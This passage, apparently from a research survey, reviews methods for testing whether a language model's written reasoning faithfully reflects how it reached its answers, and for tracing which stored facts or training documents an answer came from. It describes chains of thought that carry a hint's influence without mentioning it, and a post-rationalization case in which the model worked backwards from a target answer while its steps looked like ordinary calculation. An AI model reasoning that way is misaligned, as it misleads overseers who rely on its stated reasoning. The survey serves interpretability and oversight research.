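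Both sides are partly right, because a text can influence an answer without describing how it does so. Suppose a model answers "in time" if its reasoning contains a date in mid-March, and "late" otherwise. Deleting all the reasoning would change the answer, which shows that the reasoning affects it. But the comparison with the deadline in R4 would have no effect, and the model would still answer "in time" for a deadline of 12 March. To test whether the reasoning affects the answer in the way it describes, one has to change what a step claims and check that the answer changes accordingly.

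### Cutting, replacing and resampling the reasoning

The simplest interventions remove the reasoning. *CASE* (2026), which aims to make chains of thought more faithful, uses two. In the filler token test, the investigator replaces all the reasoning with "…" and asks for the answer again. The score is the share of questions on which the answer changes. In early answering, the investigator cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and asks for an answer each time. If the cargo model answers "in time" only after R3, and not after R1, after R2 or with no reasoning, that suggests it needed the text. If it answers "in time" before writing anything, the reasoning made no visible difference.

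Zaman and Srivastava applied the filler token test to the chains of thought that had failed the hint test. In many settings, removing the text changed more than 20% of the answers, and for one model and hint it changed 60%. They also used FUR, a method that adjusts a model's weights to make it unlearn one reasoning step, then checks whether the answer changes. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains of thought testable this way contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer. This standard is generous because one such step is enough for the whole text to count as faithful.

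Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the written reasoning carried the hint's effect by using causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate step from the part that doesn't. In the cargo example, suppose the user's hopeful remark leads the model to write "crossings on this route usually finish early". An investigator can copy this reasoning into a prompt without the remark. If the answer still moves towards "in time", the reasoning carries some of the remark's effect, although it never mentions the remark. Zaman and Srivastava report that chains of thought can carry part of a hint's effect without mentioning the hint.

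A graph extracted from this text would correctly show that the step about early crossings influenced the answer, but it wouldn't show what led to that step. None of the five facts supports early crossings, so the step would have no links leading into it, which could still give the reader a clue.

Another approach is to insert a mistake, for example by changing R1 to "arrives on 15 March", and let the model continue. If it concludes "late", the answer follows the written date. If it concludes "in time", it may not have used R1, or it may have corrected the date to match F1 and F2. A model that checks its steps would correct the date, so an unchanged answer isn't good evidence that the answer didn't depend on the written reasoning.

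Deleting or altering text also leaves the model with reasoning it might never have written. *Thought Anchors* (2025) avoids this by resampling sentences. The investigator cuts the text off just before a sentence and lets the model continue from there many times. The sentence matters if the final answers differ from those the model gives when the sentence stays in place.

This measures how much it mattered that the model wrote one sentence rather than another, which can be very little even for an essential step. If the investigator cuts off the cargo reasoning just before R1, nearly every continuation will work out the same arrival date, because F1 and F2 are still in the prompt. R1 then appears unimportant even though every continuation depends on the date. If the investigator cuts it off just before R2, the model may switch from the certificate to the express desk and still answer "in time".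 Comparing R1 only with continuations that give a different date is more informative, but a reliable model will produce few of them.

### Swapping the graph

Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, had a model write its intermediate conclusions as a graph and tested whether its answers followed the graph's content. Each puzzle, taken from the Corr2Cause benchmark, has a premise that lists which variables correlate and which are independent, and a claim such as "A and C have at least one common effect". Several causal graphs may fit the same premise, and the claim counts as true only if it holds in all of them. A single summary graph can represent them all by giving an edge a direction only where that direction is the same in every graph.

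In the first turn, the model writes this summary in a fixed format. In the second, it checks the claim against the summary, normally with the premise still visible. To test the second turn, Sun and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B a correct graph for each of 192 puzzles, which a conventional program had built from the premise. They then replaced it with another valid graph under which the claim had the opposite truth value. As a control, they only reordered the correct graph's entries.

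| What the model sees | Answer follows the swapped graph | Answer changes in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Graph and claim | 90.1% | 1.0% |
| Graph, claim and premise | 28.1% | 3.1% |

The first row shows that the model can read a graph and base its answer on it. This is stronger evidence than a filler token test provides, because the answer changes to the one the new graph implies. The control rules out the layout as the explanation.

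In the second row, which is closer to normal use, the model had two sources that disagreed. It usually kept its original answer, and followed the swapped graph in 28% of the puzzles. The percentages alone can't show whether the model relied entirely on the graph in some puzzles and entirely on the premise in others, or weighed both each time, so 28% is not a measure of how much each answer depended on the graph.

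They also don't show how often the model relies on the graph when nobody has tampered with it. A correct graph and the premise imply the same answer, so the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used. The model may normally read the answer off the graph and return to the premise only when it detects a conflict, in which case 28.1% would understate its usual reliance on the graph. Or it may solve the puzzle from the premise every time and copy the graph's answer only when it has low confidence in its own. A trace that presents the graph as the basis of the answer would be right in the first case and mostly wrong in the second.

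A developer can remove much of this uncertainty by hiding the premise in the second turn, so that the graph is the model's only source of information about the puzzle. This may lower accuracy somewhat. On 128 puzzles, the model was right 93.0% of the time when given its own graph and the premise, and 89.1% when given only the graph. The difference is five puzzles, and in some cases the model had failed to produce a usable graph. Hiding the premise also doesn't explain the first turn. If the model leaves out an edge, the trace won't show why.

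Writing the graph made the answers better and easier to inspect. Averaged over three runs, the F1 score for true claims was 86.5 with the graph and 77.5 for a version that got detailed instructions and answered in one turn. Writing the same analysis in ordinary prose scored lower than answering in one turn. But graphs don't suit every problem. On puzzles about family relations, two versions of GPT-5.6 were right 17.8% and 22.2% of the time with a graph, compared with 70.6% and 55.0% with prose.

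### Can the tests recognise a faithful explanation?

Nobody knows which explanations are faithful, so nobody can say how often early answering, filler tokens and similar tests are right. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), a different paper by the same team, created cases where the correct verdict should be known.

They start with a question such as "Is Paris the capital of France?" and edit what the model takes to be true, either by adding a false fact to the prompt or by changing the weights. One edited version has Berlin as France's capital and another has London. Both should answer "no", but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" should be faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second. A good test should score the faithful explanation higher:

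diagnosticity = share of pairs in which the faithful explanation gets the higher score

The table gives the results of five tests of chains of thought from Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on two of the four tasks (single facts and questions that combine several facts). A test that assigned scores at random would reach 0.5. The paraphrasing test rewords the reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same. CC-SHAP checks whether the parts of the input that influence the answer also influence the explanation.

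| Test | Single facts, Qwen | Single facts, Gemma | Several facts, Qwen | Several facts, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.510 | 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.490 | 0.540 |

The filler-token test worked well for Qwen on single facts, but for Gemma it usually rated the unfaithful explanation as more faithful. On questions that combine several facts, which most resemble the cargo example, no test did significantly better than chance. These results come from a February 2025 preprint, which concluded that no test beat chance on every task with both models. The version that Zaman and Srivastava published in November 2025 has a milder conclusion, that performance varies by task and model and that the filler-token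 test does best overall.

Tests that return only yes or no scored much lower. The filler token test scored 0.824 when it measured how far the answer's probability moved, but 0.008 when it recorded only whether the answer changed. A yes-or-no test often gives both explanations the same verdict, and the formula counts a tie as a failure, so the low score doesn't mean the test almost always preferred the wrong explanation. Still, a test that can't separate two explanations is of little use for choosing between them. The team's later defence of chains of thought that omit a hint relies partly on this yes-or-no version, so it is stronger evidence that the text mattered than that it was accurate.

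The benchmark also has weaknesses. It assumes that the edits worked, but on one task, which used analogies between countries and their capitals, the supposedly faithful explanation came out as more natural than the unfaithful one for the edited models in fewer than half of the pairs. The team also wrote most of the explanations to match the edits instead of taking them from the models. An explanation can name the right fact even if the model would have answered the same way without reading it, and a filler token test would then correctly find no effect. So part of the disagreement may arise because the tests measure whether the model needed the text, while the benchmark measures whether the text gives the right reason.

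Cutting or scrambling the reasoning, like removing passages from a prompt, can change an answer simply because the remaining text is strange. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) proposes a test based on the model's internal computations, partly to avoid this problem. The test requires access to the model itself, not just its output.

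## Can dependencies on facts stored in the model be traced?

The capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin because Dallas is in Texas and Austin is the capital of Texas. A user who asks for this capital normally supplies neither fact, so a model that answers correctly takes both from its weights, and an investigator has no passage to remove from the prompt. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" changes the question but not the stored facts. Adding "Suppose Dallas were in California" puts a new premise in the prompt, so the result shows how the model treats that premise, not which facts it relied on before.

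The same gap appears in the cargo example if the user leaves out the crossing time and the model still answers "in time". Removal tests can't show whether the model used a typical crossing time or gave a default answer. Researchers have looked for stored facts by following the computation inside the model, changing its weights, and searching its training text.

### Attribution graphs

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every token. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each token separately, using many units called neurons. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains little.

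Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method developed at the AI company Anthropic that draws a graph of the computation behind one token of the output:

1. The researchers train a replacement for the MLPs. It consists of features, units that reproduce the MLPs' output with only a few active at once. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of Texas.
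2. They run the model on one prompt and hold the attention patterns, which determine where information moves, at their values from that run. They also add error terms to cover whatever the replacement gets wrong, so that its output on this prompt exactly matches the model's.
3. A program computes the links between features. The weight of a link from feature s to feature t is the activity of s multiplied by the strength of the connection from s to t. A feature's total input is the sum of the links leading into it.
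4. The program prunes the graph to the nodes and links that contribute most to the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and lowers the share of the behaviour explained by only 20%.
5. The researchers label features by looking at texts that activate them, and group those with similar meanings.
6. They strengthen or suppress features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

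The last step is essential because the replacement can produce the same output as the model in a different way.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, using a replacement with 30 million features. They gave it the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate features that make the model name a capital. Both paths lead to features for saying "Austin". The team then tested these links in the model itself:

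| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | The Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the "capital" features | The features for naming a capital weaken, but the Texas features hardly change |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | The model's completion is no longer a capital |
| Suppress the Texas features and activate those for California | The model answers "Sacramento" |

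The intermediate conclusion flipped in the last row appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Halpern's solution to the Suzy and Billy example requires controlling a step like this, which can't be done by changing the prompt.

The graph also contains direct links from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have had a shortcut, perhaps from texts that mention both cities, as well as inferring the answer through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues find such parallel paths in almost every prompt they investigate. A trace that listed only the two geographical facts would omit the shortcut. The swap doesn't show how much each path contributed, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features. When they swapped in places that weren't US states, they had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer.

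Turning such a graph into a provenance trace also takes some interpretation. The concepts Dallas and Texas are nodes, and the stored fact that Dallas is in Texas corresponds roughly to the link between them. But the link shows only that one set of features activates another, not whether the relation is "is in" or "often appears with".

Attribution graphs can also expose post-rationalization. In one of the team's cases, the model started from a target answer and worked backwards to an intermediate value that would lead to it. Someone reading only the written steps would see what looked like an ordinary calculation towards that answer.

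### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried and published successful cases. For the other prompts, the graph can leave out the interesting part of the computation.

Holding the attention patterns fixed is a particular problem for tracing stored facts. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, so it leaves out the one fact a reader would want. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the method to explain attention patterns through the features that interact to produce them.

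The error terms hide other steps, because they have links leading out but none leading in, and nobody can interpret them. When the team disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show why the model refused.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To explain why the model answered, a graph would have to include these suppressed features.

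Without error terms, the largest replacement for a small test model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of a varied set of prompts, which excluded those where the original was wrong or very confident. With error terms, the outputs match exactly, but the two models can still respond differently when someone changes a feature, and the differences grow from layer to layer. The graph's estimate of how strongly one feature influences another correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. A link in the graph is therefore a good reason to run a test on the original model, but it can't replace that test.

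### Reading intermediate conclusions as words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a cheaper way to read intermediate conclusions. Their "Jacobian lens" estimates which words the numbers in a given layer would make the model more likely to write, now or later. For each layer, they compute

J = average of (change in the last layer's values / change in this layer's values)

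over 1,000 prompts. Applying J to the values from a new run, followed by the model's usual step for choosing a token, gives a ranked list of words. The averaging matters because it picks out concepts the model could put into words in many contexts, including ones it leaves unsaid in this one.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team replaced the spider component of the internal values with the ant component, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, using a randomly chosen alternative from the same category. The answer that fitted the new intermediate conclusion ranked first in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

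Gurnee and colleagues checked whether the swap had changed the answer directly, as it would have if the spider component already contained the number 8. They compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answers themselves. The concept swap took effect in earlier layers, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had worked out the answer. In the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 also reached the top of the list in that order.

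A concept's presence in the list doesn't show that it influenced the answer. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal values. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. "Spanish" was in the list for both tasks. Copying the list into a trace would repeat the mistake of treating every document in a prompt as a source of the answer.

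It is also unclear how well the lens would reveal a fact the model recalls in a single step, such as Berlin being the capital of Germany. The team suppressed the ten strongest concepts at each token, apart from words the model was about to write. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero in the most severe version, while scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU hardly changed. Anthropic concludes in its summary that recalling simple facts doesn't involve these concepts. But scores on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5, so recall can't be as separate from these concepts as the summary suggests.

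The lens covers only concepts named by a single token, and some of its lists make no sense to a human reader. The lists also don't show how concepts are linked. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear, but the reader has to guess how they fit together. An attribution graph shows those links but takes much more work to produce.

### Changing a stored fact

Swapping Texas for California changes an intermediate conclusion in a single run, whereas knowledge editing changes the stored fact itself, usually by altering the weights so that the model gives a new answer about one subject. For example, an edit could replace (Dallas, state, Texas) with (Dallas, state, California). If the model then names Sacramento as the capital of the state containing Dallas, its answer probably depended on the edited fact. Zaman and Srivastava used such edits to create test cases for faithfulness metrics.

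Early evaluations checked whether the model gave the new fact when asked in different words, and whether unrelated facts stayed the same. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits that also tests the consequences. In one example, the edit adds Nicholas Carminowe to the siblings of the musician Prince:

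| Question after the edit | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Who are Carminowe's siblings? | Prince is now among them |
| What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Carminowe's profession is now among them |
| Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe is now among them, since Prince founded it |
| Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe is now among them, since this is Prince's full name |
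| Is Tyka Nelson Prince's sibling? | Still yes |
| Who is Prince's mother? | No change |

Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five models. The methods changed the chosen fact but often failed to change what followed from it, though larger models did better. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked best. That helps someone who wants correct answers, but the model is then reading the fact in a passage, so the result is weak evidence about the stored one.

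*MQuAKE* (2023) found the same problem with questions that combine several facts. After edits that reflected real changes in the world, GPT-J recalled the new facts almost perfectly with every editing method except ordinary fine-tuning, but it did much worse than before the edits on questions that needed a further step. Letting it write out its reasoning helped a great deal. The model could apparently retrieve a new fact when it had to state it, but often failed to use it when answering directly. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), performance generally falls as the number of steps grows.

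### Why a failed edit is hard to interpret

Suppose that, after the edit, the model places Dallas in California but still gives Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The edit may have changed how the model answers direct questions about Dallas without changing the information it uses in longer inferences. But the model may instead have stored a separate association between Dallas and Austin, as the direct links in the attribution graph suggest. In that case the edit worked, and the unchanged answer correctly shows that the model didn't depend on the edited fact.

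The order of the steps inside the model could also matter. Lindsey and colleagues cite research on two-step questions in which the model retrieves the intermediate fact too late, in layers that can no longer retrieve the next one. An edit that supplies "California" in a late layer might fail for the same reason.

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) helps to separate these explanations. It edits GPT-J-6B and tests 240 questions in which the edited fact is the first step and 359 in which it is the second. For each question, it checks whether the model gives the edited fact when the prompt is reworded, whether it still gives the other fact, and whether it answers the full question correctly. A model that passes the first two checks and fails the third has both facts but doesn't combine them. The study also varies which layers it edits and how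 often it repeats the edit. If repeating the edit in another layer makes the model answer the full question correctly, the first edit was probably incomplete.

Which wrong answer the model gives is also a clue. "Austin" would fit a separately stored association, while an unrelated city would suggest that the edit had damaged something. Neither is conclusive, since the model would also answer "Austin" if the edit never reached the relevant computation.

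A changed answer can also mislead. *ChainEdit* (2025) cites evidence that an edit can spill over to irrelevant facts, especially those with similar internal representations. If the edited model gives Sacramento as the capital of every southern state, its new answer about Dallas is weak evidence that the original answer depended on the edited fact. An investigator can check for spillover by asking the same question about Houston, for which the answer should stay the same.

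*ChainEdit* uses logical rules to extend an edit to its consequences. This is a sensible way to keep a model consistent, but the edit could no longer show whether those consequences depend on the original fact, because the editor would have changed them directly. A test for dependencies has to change only one fact, and models edited that way tend to become inconsistent.

### Looking for the training text

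A trace could also list the text from which the model learned a fact. *TRAK* (2023) describes this task, fact tracing, as finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. The direct test is to compare the model with one trained without the example, as Worledge and colleagues describe, but training a new model for every document is infeasible.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They use gradients, which show how each weight would have to change to make a text more likely. If similar changes would make both a training example and the model's answer more likely, training on that example probably made the answer more likely. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as effective on a small scale but too computationally demanding for training data with trillions of tokens.

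Even a perfect estimate of each training example's influence could be unhelpful. Thousands of documents may state that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and a model trained without one of them would still give the same answer. The answer is overdetermined, so listing the top five documents would misrepresent where it came from.

Tests of fact tracing can also treat support as if it were influence. FTRACE-TREX, the benchmark that *TRAK* uses, trains an existing model further on a set of abstracts and selects facts that the model answers correctly after this training but not before. It then scores a tracing method by whether the method finds the abstracts that express the same fact. Those abstracts support the fact and are likely sources, but an abstract that never states the fact could also have influenced the answer, and the benchmark would count finding it as a mistake.

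### OLMoTrace: the same words in the training data

OLMoTrace doesn't estimate influence. It looks for passages of an answer that appear word for word in the training data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, that means searching 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. It works as follows:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur in the training data, without crossing the end of a sentence or splitting a word.
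2. It multiplies the overall frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products. These tend to be long or contain rare words. An answer of 458 tokens keeps up to 23 of them.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the question and the answer together.

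The search is fast because the team sorted every position in the training text in advance, in dictionary order by the words that follow it. To find the longest match for part of an answer, the program finds where that part would fall in this order and compares it with the entries on either side. On 98 conversations, finding the matches and documents took 4.46 seconds on average.

A reader can open a document that matches the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and can often follow it to the original web page. The team also found that a step in a correctly solved math problem, which calculated a binomial coefficient as 210, appeared in the data from the last stage of training. They suggest such matches can help people explore how a model learned to calculate.

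Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the output, or as evidence or citations for it. As a rule of thumb, though, they assume that texts with the same words are likely to have influenced it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes further and describes the process as identifying memorised content. Its example is a short biography of Celine Dion, parts of which match the training data. A long, unusual match makes memorisation plausible, but a short one, such as a date and place of birth, could come from any of many pages, or the model could have combined familiar words by itself.

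The opposite error is easier to demonstrate. A model can learn a fact from one wording and express it in another, so there is no match to find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this with code whose variables and functions had been renamed. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of seven tokens, which seldom contained a changed name. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, it scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks. Each changed name breaks a long match into short ones that many documents share.

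### What could go into a user's trace

These methods would add different kinds of entries to a trace, and they need access to different things:

| Method | Possible entry | Cost | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | Intermediate concepts and the links between them, for one token | Training the replacement once, then often one to two hours of a specialist's time per graph, plus tests | Weights |
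| Jacobian lens | Intermediate concepts without links | One calculation per model, then one matrix multiplication per layer | Weights |
| Knowledge editing | The answer after a change to a stored fact | An edit and several control questions per fact | Weights |
| Influence functions | Training examples that probably affected the answer | Too high for the largest datasets | Weights and training data |
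| OLMoTrace | Training documents with the same words | About 4.5 seconds per answer, with 40 terabytes of fast storage | Answer and full training data |

The owner of a closed model could run any of these methods, but its users can't. For models with public weights, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library that computes attribution graphs, displays them in a browser and lets users test them by changing features. The library requires that someone has already trained a replacement for the model. OLMoTrace can work without the weights, but it needs all of the training data, which few companies publish.

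A trace for the Dallas question could list Texas as an intermediate conclusion and report that replacing it with California changed the answer to Sacramento. It would also need to mention the direct path from Dallas to Austin. Beside the claim that Austin is the capital of Texas, the trace could show a matching training document with a label such as "same wording in the training data". If the trace listed the document as a source, readers would think the answer came from it.

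A program can sometimes detect a missing stored fact without any of these tools. If the cargo prompt gives only the departure date, the step to the arrival date has one link where it needs two, and the program can mark the gap as "crossing time not in the prompt". The reader then knows which value to look up, though not what the model used instead.

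## How can a claim's dependencies be shown on screen?

Most readers of an AI answer see numbered markers that open a source, not a dependency graph. A marker doesn't show whether a conclusion needs all of its supporting facts or only one, or how much a fact would have to change to alter the conclusion, such as how long a crossing would have to take before the cargo is late. To show more, a designer has to decide how much text each link covers, which kinds of link to distinguish, how to arrange them, and whether readers can change a fact and see the result.

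### Documents, sentences or claims

A link to a whole document leaves the reader to find the relevant passage. *TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) instead traces each sentence of a summary or answer to individual source sentences. In its examples with one source document, a sentence draws on an average of 1.7 source sentences in English and 7 in Chinese, probably because the Chinese sentences are much longer (about 115 tokens, compared with 26). A reader who opens seven source sentences for one sentence still has to work out which part of it each one relates to.

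Splitting a sentence into claims lets the display show which facts each claim depends on. For example, "The ship arrives on 13 March and customs clears the cargo the same day" contains two claims. The first depends on F1 and F2, and the second on F4 or F5. A single marker would attach all four facts to the whole sentence and would not show that either F4 or F5 is enough for the second claim.

VeriTrail splits its final text into claims before it looks for evidence. *HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) does the same for summaries, but keeps each claim as close as possible to an original sentence so that the splitting neither introduces nor hides errors. It also replaces pronouns with the nouns they refer to, so "it arrives on 13 March" becomes "the ship arrives on 13 March". If the system misidentifies what "it" refers to, the reader will be checking a claim that isn't in the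 answer. A display should therefore highlight the original words whenever someone selects a rewritten claim.

### Kinds of link

Zhu and colleagues give each link one of four types. The examples and checks in this table apply them to the cargo.

| Type | Relation to the source | Example | What a reader should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Copies all or part of it | "The crossing takes 10 days" | Whether the words match |
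| Compression | Paraphrases or summarises it | "A ten-day crossing", from a paragraph about the route | Whether the short version omits a condition |
| Inference | Follows from it by reasoning | Arrival on 13 March | Which other facts the step needs |
| Others | Any other relation, such as negation | "There is no express desk", from a page listing one | Whether the source contradicts the claim |

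These labels would save readers time if they were reliable. The best model in the tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro with a search step, scored an F1 of 65 for finding the right source sentences, but only 39 when the type also had to be right. People found the types harder too, agreeing less on them than on the source sentences in every group of examples.

GPT-4o labelled 311 of 672 inference links as compression, slightly more than the 299 it labelled correctly. A reader who sees "compression" will look for the same content in one passage and may not notice that the claim needs a second fact. The "inference" label was also unreliable, since only 31% of the links that received it were inferences. An ordinary program can confirm a quotation label without a model by comparing the words.

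The types describe how two texts relate. Zhu and colleagues didn't rerun whatever produced the answers and summaries, so even a correct "quotation" label doesn't show that one text influenced the other.

HalluTree uses a similar distinction to decide how to check a claim. If a passage could directly confirm or refute the claim, two small models compare it with the source, and the system rejects the claim only if both models reject it. If the claim requires reasoning, GPT-4o lists numbered premises and derives each step from them, with references such as "by #3". HalluTree's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on supported and unsupported summaries) was 74.6% across five datasets. Treating every claim as directly checkable lowered it to 67.2%, and treating every claim as an inference lowered it to 72.6%. A specialised model that gives only a verdict scored slightly higher, at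 76.1%.

Oomen and colleagues write that a reviewer can find the exact premise that would need revision to flip the verdict. Their example is a claim that SriLankan Airlines flies only Airbus aircraft, apart from a discontinued air taxi service. The verdict is "not supported", and the decisive premise is that the source contains no information about the current fleet. To flip this verdict, someone would have to add a passage rather than revise an existing one. The evaluation measures how accurate the verdicts are, but doesn't test whether reviewers find the decisive premise or whether changing it would flip the verdict.

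Another weakness is that the evidence beside a directly checkable claim may be a post-rationalization. The two small models produce the verdict, and GPT-4o then looks for passages to display with it, so the reader may see a passage that neither small model relied on.

*LEDGER* (2026) avoids one source of such errors by building its graph from the records of an agent's session instead of asking the agent what it did. Its links connect claims to actions, checks and saved files, so a reader can trace a claim to a command's output. The links that carry meaning, such as one from a check to a claim, still have to be inferred.

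### Marks, panels, trees and graphs

An inline mark lets the reader stay in the text but can show only a word or a number. A side panel has room for the source passage next to the claim. In GraphRAGProv, for example, selecting a fact's identifier opens the words it came from. An expandable tree can also show intermediate conclusions, but if one fact supports two of them, the tree has to show it twice or leave out a link. A graph can show the fact once, with a line to each conclusion, but more lines cross as the trace grows.

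A proposal in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) combines several of these layouts. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, and what it describes is an idea for a system, not a working product. A reader would hover over any claim in an article, a post or an AI's output and get either an expandable tree or a "trust digest", a single screen explaining why the claim seems reliable or contested. Behind this display, the system would:

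1. Split documents into small claims, and tag each with its context, whether it is original, and whether it is a matter of fact or opinion.
2. Follow citations back to their sources to build a tree, and estimate links where the author cites nothing.
3. Score the reliability of each source, looking for circular citations and conflicts of interest, and pass the scores along the tree.
4. Store the results in public databases, where people can endorse or object to individual links.

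Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle, but expects full coverage to be expensive and errors to accumulate when language models process each other's results. It also suggests treating AI outputs without sources as weak evidence, which could encourage developers to make outputs easier to audit.

The sketch leaves the scoring rule open. The rule would have to distinguish claims that need all of their facts ("and") from claims that need only one of several ("or"). Suppose a claim needs F1, F2 and F3, and each independently has a 90% chance of being true. Their average is 90%, but the chance that all three are true is about 73%. Averaging would also hide a single unreliable fact among many reliable ones, even if the claim depends on it. A digest of source reliability could show that every source is excellent without revealing that two more days at sea would make the cargo late.

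Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared four layouts in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They assigned each of 125 students to one layout and had them check ten solutions to school mathematics problems, nine of which contained a planted error.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Wrong step found |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
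| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Lines of simplified program code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Someone who marked every solution as wrong would have scored 90% on the verdicts, so the last column is more informative. All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text in both columns, but their verdict scores didn't differ significantly from each other. All three also had a side panel, a summary of the problem and coloured variables, so the study doesn't show how much the graph itself helped. The paper reports the same overall test statistic for verdicts, wrong steps and response times, which is probably a copying error.

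A graph isn't always the better choice. *Graphionale* (2026) turns a model's written reasons into an argument graph that readers can open in stages. People found the graph more helpful and satisfying for visual reasoning tasks, but it made them worse at judging when to trust the model.

### Letting readers change the reasoning

Pang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Reasoning*, built Hippo, which lets a user edit a model's reasoning and get a new answer:

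1. DeepSeek-R1 writes its reasoning, and GPT-4o arranges it as a tree of topics.
2. The tree appears branch by branch, and pauses where the user's circumstances matter, for instance at a question about their budget.
3. The user can edit, add, delete or regenerate parts of the tree.
4. DeepSeek-R1 answers the original question again, with the edited reasoning in place of its own.
5. Hovering over a sentence in the new answer highlights related parts of the tree.

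GPT-4o finds the links in step 5 by comparing meanings. Pang and colleagues state that these links don't show what caused the answer, but a user who sees a sentence and a topic light up together could easily assume that they do.

Sixteen people tried Hippo and an editable plain-text version on personal dilemmas, such as whether to intervene in the finances of parents with cognitive decline. On seven-point scales, Hippo raised their sense of control from 4.19 to 5.75 and their awareness of the model's assumptions from 4.69 to 6.25. Their satisfaction with the response and caution in reading it didn't change significantly. Even with Hippo, they rarely edited anything unless the system prompted them to. The dilemmas have no correct answer, so the study can't show whether people made better decisions. It also didn't measure how much the answers would have changed if the model had run again with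 unedited reasoning.

In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026), a model works on problems with known answers. It labels each part of its reasoning as a fact, premise, partial result and so on, and adds references to the parts it builds on. Clicking a part highlights its dependencies. If a reader corrects a step, the model keeps the earlier steps and rewrites the later ones. The references are the model's own statements about its text, so they have the same weakness as citations.

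| Measure | Structured reasoning | Ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (out of 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (out of 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Answers judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 36% | 60% |

The 80 participants rated the structured version significantly higher on the first two measures. The other differences weren't significant and showed no sign of improvement. The last row covers only people who recognised at least one mistake, 13 of 37 with the structured version and 24 of 43 with the ordinary one. Schröppel suggests length could be the reason, since the structured reasoning was about three times as long.

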